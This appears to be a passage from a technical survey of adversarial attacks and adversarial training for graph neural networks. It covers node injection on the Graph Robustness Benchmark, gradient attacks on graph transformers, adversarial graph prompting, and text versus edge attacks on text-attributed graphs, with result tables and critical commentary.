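Some attackers can create new accounts but can't alter existing ones. For this case, *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) lets the attacker add a limited number of nodes, each with a limited number of links, and choose their features within a fixed range. On the benchmark's version of Cora, the limits are 60 new papers with 20 links each. That allows up to 1,200 new links, or about 1.5 for each of the 804 test papers, which have 3.2 links on average.

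The test is inductive, unlike the one in KDD Cup 2020, an earlier competition where a defender could memorise the genuine nodes and recognise the injected ones.

Adversarial training follows the same pattern as for edge flips, with a different inner attack. After a warm-up on the clean graph, each iteration adds 20 new nodes to Cora's training graph and adjusts their features over ten gradient steps to raise the loss on the genuine training nodes. It then updates the model once to lower that loss. The loss excludes the injected nodes because they have no true class.

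The table includes SPEIT and TDGIA, two of the strongest attacks. SPEIT won the 2020 competition, and TDGIA places its nodes around targets whose position in the graph makes them vulnerable. AMiner is a citation network of about 660,000 papers. RobustGCN represents each node by a mean and a variance. GIN and TAGCN are other GNN designs.

| Accuracy on all test nodes (%) | No attack | SPEIT | TDGIA |
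|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, RobustGCN, ordinary training | 84.8 | 79.9 | 74.6 |
| Cora, RobustGCN, injection training | 86.1 | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| Cora, GAT, injection training | 85.6 | 85.4 | 84.6 |
| Cora, GIN, layer normalisation | 77.2 | 64.8 | 76.1 |
| Cora, GIN, injection training | 74.9 | 63.1 | 70.5 |
| AMiner, GAT, ordinary training | 68.0 | 63.6 | 56.6 |
| AMiner, GAT, injection training | 67.9 | 68.0 | 67.7 |
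| AMiner, TAGCN, layer normalisation | 64.9 | 62.6 | 59.1 |
| AMiner, TAGCN, injection training | 67.1 | 63.8 | 57.2 |

RobustGCN and GAT with injection training took the first two places on both networks. With the same training, GIN came only eighth on Cora and TAGCN ninth on AMiner, each behind the same architecture with layer normalisation. For TAGCN, the difference under TDGIA is well within the variation between runs. The training helped most on nodes with few links. On the lowest-degree third of AMiner's test nodes, TDGIA cut the ordinary GAT's accuracy from 59.9% to 42.4%, but the injection-trained GAT's only from 59.7% to 59.5%.

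These scores probably overstate the robustness of the trained models, because Zheng and colleagues computed every gradient-based attack on an ordinary GCN and reused it against the other models. On AMiner, the trained GAT was slightly more accurate under SPEIT than on the clean graph. In the adaptive edge attacks of Gosch and colleagues, an adversarially trained GAT never matched GPRGNN. GAT's high rank here could come from the weaker attacks or from a real advantage, since GAT can learn to give little weight to a new neighbour with odd features.

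### Graph transformers

In the fake-news test mentioned earlier, Foth and colleagues computed injection attacks against the models themselves. The attacker can't invent features but can attach real users from other retweet trees, as long as the original retweets stay in place and the result is still a tree. No attacked tree contained nodes less similar to their neighbours than those in the training data, so removing unusually dissimilar nodes would not have stopped the attack.

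The models were Graphormer and four other graph transformers, in which every node can use information from every other node. These models take in the edges through positional encodings, which are numbers computed from the graph, or through separate attention rules for connected and unconnected pairs of nodes. A GCN can process an edge of weight 0.3, but many of these components can't. Graphormer, for example, has learned numbers for distances of 3 and 4 but none for 3.3. When a component can't process fractional values, PR-BCD has no usable gradient.

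Foth and colleagues therefore search on a relaxed copy of the model. The copy has to agree with the original on every real graph, change continuously in between, and need little extra computation. They relax each component differently:

- **Degrees and distances (Graphormer).** The copy interpolates between the two nearest whole-number entries, and an edge of weight $p$ has length $1/p$. Suppose two nodes are four links apart and the attack joins them with weight 0.3. Their distance falls to 3.33, so the copy uses two-thirds of the entry for 3 and one-third of the entry for 4. An edge of weight 0.1 has length 10 and leaves the distance at 4. At such small weights, the distance gives no gradient for that edge, though the node degrees still do.
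- **Attention limited to neighbours (SAN and Polynormer).** The copy multiplies each neighbour's term in the attention average by the weight of the edge.
- **Eigenvectors (SAN and GPS).** The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, and when two eigenvalues are equal, so is the choice of eigenvectors. Exact gradients can therefore be unstable or undefined. The copy uses a first-order estimate of how the eigenvectors shift.
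- **Random walks (GRIT).** The encodings are probabilities that already vary smoothly with the edge weights, so they need no special treatment.

#### How fragile the five architectures were

The table shows three of the five architectures, with the lowest accuracy to which any variant of the gradient attack reduced them in an ablation. Politifact and Gossipcop are the two fake-news datasets. CLUSTER consists of synthetic graphs with six groups of nodes, and the model has to assign each node to its group. GRIT's two fake-news columns appear to be swapped in the paper, and the table corrects this.

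| Accuracy (%), clean / random changes / gradient attack | CLUSTER, 1% of edges | Politifact, 10% | Gossipcop, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphormer | 77.9 / 66.5 / 46.8 | 92.0 / 85.0 / 66.5 | 98.0 / 61.5 / 38.0 |
| GRIT | 79.0 / 69.1 / 44.1 | 84.0 / 82.0 / 73.5 | 98.0 / 76.0 / 34.5 |
| SAN | 76.1 / 65.7 / 53.9 | 86.0 / 86.0 / 77.0 | 98.0 / 87.5 / 89.5 |

In some of the fake-news tests, an attack budget of 2% was enough to halve a model's accuracy. If Gossipcop's two classes are about equally common, Graphormer and GRIT did worse on it than random guessing. The GCN was considerably more robust than some of the transformers on the fake-news datasets. On CLUSTER, the transformers were more robust than the message-passing models at small budgets.

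Part of the damage on CLUSTER comes from the task's design. Only one node in each group has a label, and most of the attack's edge flips involved these nodes. When Foth and colleagues forbade such flips, Graphormer's accuracy under the strongest attack in the ablation was 60.0% instead of 46.8%.

SAN looks the most robust of the three, but the attack on it may have been weaker. On Gossipcop, random changes harmed SAN slightly more than any gradient variant did, although the difference is only one of the 50 test graphs. On a set of Reddit discussion graphs, flips computed on a GCN also harmed SAN more than flips computed on SAN itself.

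#### Adversarial training for Graphormer

Foth and colleagues adversarially trained only one of the five transformers, Graphormer, with budgets of 5% to 15% of the edges and four to six replays of each batch. Graphormer gained far more than a GCN did, as described in the section on training, but they plot the gains as curves without giving numbers. This experiment doesn't show whether GRIT, GPS or Polynormer would gain as much.

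The attack uses the relaxed model, but each parameter update uses a sampled graph with whole edges, so Graphormer trains only on graphs that could occur. The attack handles the graphs in a batch one at a time, so a batch of 32 needs at least 64 times as many model evaluations as ordinary training. The method also has to recompute positional encodings for every perturbed graph, although they are normally computed once, before training.

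A version for injection attacks may need less computation. In the ablations, weighting each new node by its estimated probability of being connected to the graph was usually enough. An attack that used only this relaxation was often among the strongest, and it needs no gradients through the positional encodings.

### Frozen models with learned prompts

When labels are scarce, a modeller can take a GNN that somebody has already trained on a large unlabelled collection, freeze its parameters and train only a small addition. One such addition is a prompt, a vector added to each node's features. Zhang, Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Robust Graph Fine-Tuning with Adversarial Graph Prompting*, train prompts adversarially:

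$$\min_{\phi} \; \max_{E_X,\, E_A} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\Theta^*, \phi}(X + E_X,\; A + E_A),\; y\big) .$$

The pre-trained parameters $\Theta^*$ stay fixed, and $\phi$ contains the prompts and the final classifier. The attacker perturbs features ($E_X$) and edges ($E_A$) together. At each layer $l$, a small network computes the prompt from the node's current representation $H^{(l)}$:

$$P^{(l)} = \text{BatchNorm}\big(\sigma(H^{(l)} W_d)\, W_u\big) .$$

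The matrix $W_d$ compresses 300 numbers to 64, and $W_u$ expands them again, so the trained part has 2.6% as many parameters as the full model.

Training begins with 30 epochs on clean graphs. After that, each update starts with a joint attack, which adds noise along the sign of the feature gradient and selects edge flips by their gradients. The loss combines the error on the attacked graph, the error on the clean graph, and the disagreement between the two predictions. The printed formula for limiting the feature noise swaps the minimum and maximum, which would set every entry to $-\epsilon$. An implementation should clip each entry to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$.

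The tests used seven datasets of molecules and measured ROC-AUC, on which random guessing scores 50. With up to 40% of the edges changed, the adversarial prompts averaged 72.4, compared with 65.1 for the next best method. Under the joint attack, they averaged 68.9, compared with 58.5. The gain varied widely between datasets, and on one covering drug side effects, the adversarial prompts scored 57.1 under the joint attack and the next best method scored 56.5.

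The results show that adversarial training can work with nearly all of a model's parameters frozen. They don't establish that prompts are the best place for the trainable parameters, because none of the five competing methods in these comparisons trained on attacked graphs. Comparing prompts with an adapter or a fully trainable model, trained against the same attack, would help test this.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that, for any perturbation, some set of prompts cancels it exactly. But the formula for those prompts contains the perturbation itself, so computing them requires knowing the perturbation. In the toy attack from the first section, if the network summed values instead of averaging them, adding 1.6 to the target's value would cancel the fake neighbour's −1.6. But at the first layer, the prompt depends only on the target's own value of 0.4, which is the same with and without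 the attack, so the network cannot apply the correction only when it is needed.

Testing on molecules limits what can be concluded about security from the experiment. Molecules in one of the datasets average 34 atoms and about 37 bonds, so a 40% budget allows roughly 15 changed bonds. The result is a different compound, which may be chemically impossible, and the original label may no longer apply. Foth and colleagues left molecules out of their tests because attacks on molecules have little practical relevance. On a payment network, the same training would need budgets based on what an attacker could do there.

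### Nodes that carry text

On Cora, each feature stands for a word, so masking one has a clear meaning. Many newer systems use a language model such as RoBERTa to turn a node's text into a list of numbers. Changing one word can shift all of these numbers, and setting a single number to zero doesn't correspond to any particular edit of the text.

*Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (Lei, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compared attacks on text and on edges across ten networks. In the inductive evasion tests, the edge attack flipped 20% of the edges, using gradients from an ordinary GCN. For the text attack, a language model rewrote the text of 40% of the test nodes so that it no longer fitted their class.

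Models that did well against edge attacks tended to do badly against rewritten text, and vice versa. GNNGuard, which removes links between nodes with dissimilar features, was among the best under edge attacks but vulnerable to rewritten text. An ordinary GCN or GAT showed the opposite pattern. This is probably because a similarity filter makes each prediction depend more on the node's own text. Once an attacker rewrites that text, the node's genuine neighbours look dissimilar, and the filter removes the links to them that could have corrected the error.

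The test may exaggerate the trade-off. If somebody rewrites a database paper to be about robotics, "robotics" is arguably the right answer, but the test counts it as an error. A GCN that still predicts "databases" would then be over-robust in the sense of Gosch and colleagues, rather than robust.

#### Training on text noise and edge noise together

Lei and colleagues also added noise to the training data of language models adapted to graphs. Edge noise helped against edge attacks and text noise helped against text attacks, but training on both kinds at once did not protect against both. Text noise could also greatly reduce clean accuracy, as it did for GraphGPT, one of these models.

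| Clean accuracy of GraphGPT (%) | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | WikiCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 81.1 | 74.4 | 94.1 | 82.3 |
| With edge noise | 80.6 | 74.6 | 94.1 | 82.3 |
| With text noise | 66.8 | 57.4 | 86.2 | 64.6 |

The text noise was random, so the experiment does not directly test gradient-based adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues trained on joint perturbations of molecular graphs and outperformed competing methods against feature attacks, edge attacks and both together. But their feature noise changes numerical values by a limited amount, whereas the text noise gives a node text from another class and keeps its original label. Joint training may therefore work against limited numerical changes but fail when the text no longer matches the label.

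SFT-auto, which best balanced robustness to the two attacks, trains a language model to flag text that seems out of place and then classifies the flagged nodes from their neighbours alone. If a node's text is sound but most of its neighbours are dissimilar, SFT-auto keeps the text and filters the neighbours. The training examples contain text swapped in from other classes, which resembles the test attack, so a subtler edit might escape detection.

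#### Attacks that depend on the encoder

The choice of text encoder can make an attack look much weaker than it is. Lei and colleagues used TextFooler, which substitutes individual words, with the MiniLM encoder. Under this attack, a GCN on Cora was 57.3% accurate when it also used MiniLM, but 87.4% accurate when it used RoBERTa.

The same pattern held for injected text. An attack added 60 papers to Cora, with text written to match harmful word counts. The GCN's accuracy was 59.3% with word counts as features and 85.4% with RoBERTa embeddings. Switching encoders therefore defeats an attacker who guessed the wrong one, but this result is little evidence of how well it works against an attacker who knows the model's encoder.

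#### What to do about feature masks

The masks described earlier still model deleted words when the features are word counts, but masking encoder outputs is better understood as a way to reduce overfitting. A modeller who expects text attacks should edit the text itself and rerun the encoder, which takes much more computation than zeroing entries. The edits should not change the node's class, so the modeller might remove a few sentences instead of replacing the whole text.

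The trade-off also matters for masks meant to protect against edge attacks. One reason In and colleagues introduced their masks was to make the model use node features more fully. That helps when the features are trustworthy, but it could increase the damage from rewritten text. Lei and colleagues didn't test feature masks, so a modeller who combines masks with edge flips should measure accuracy under a text attack, an edge attack and both at once.
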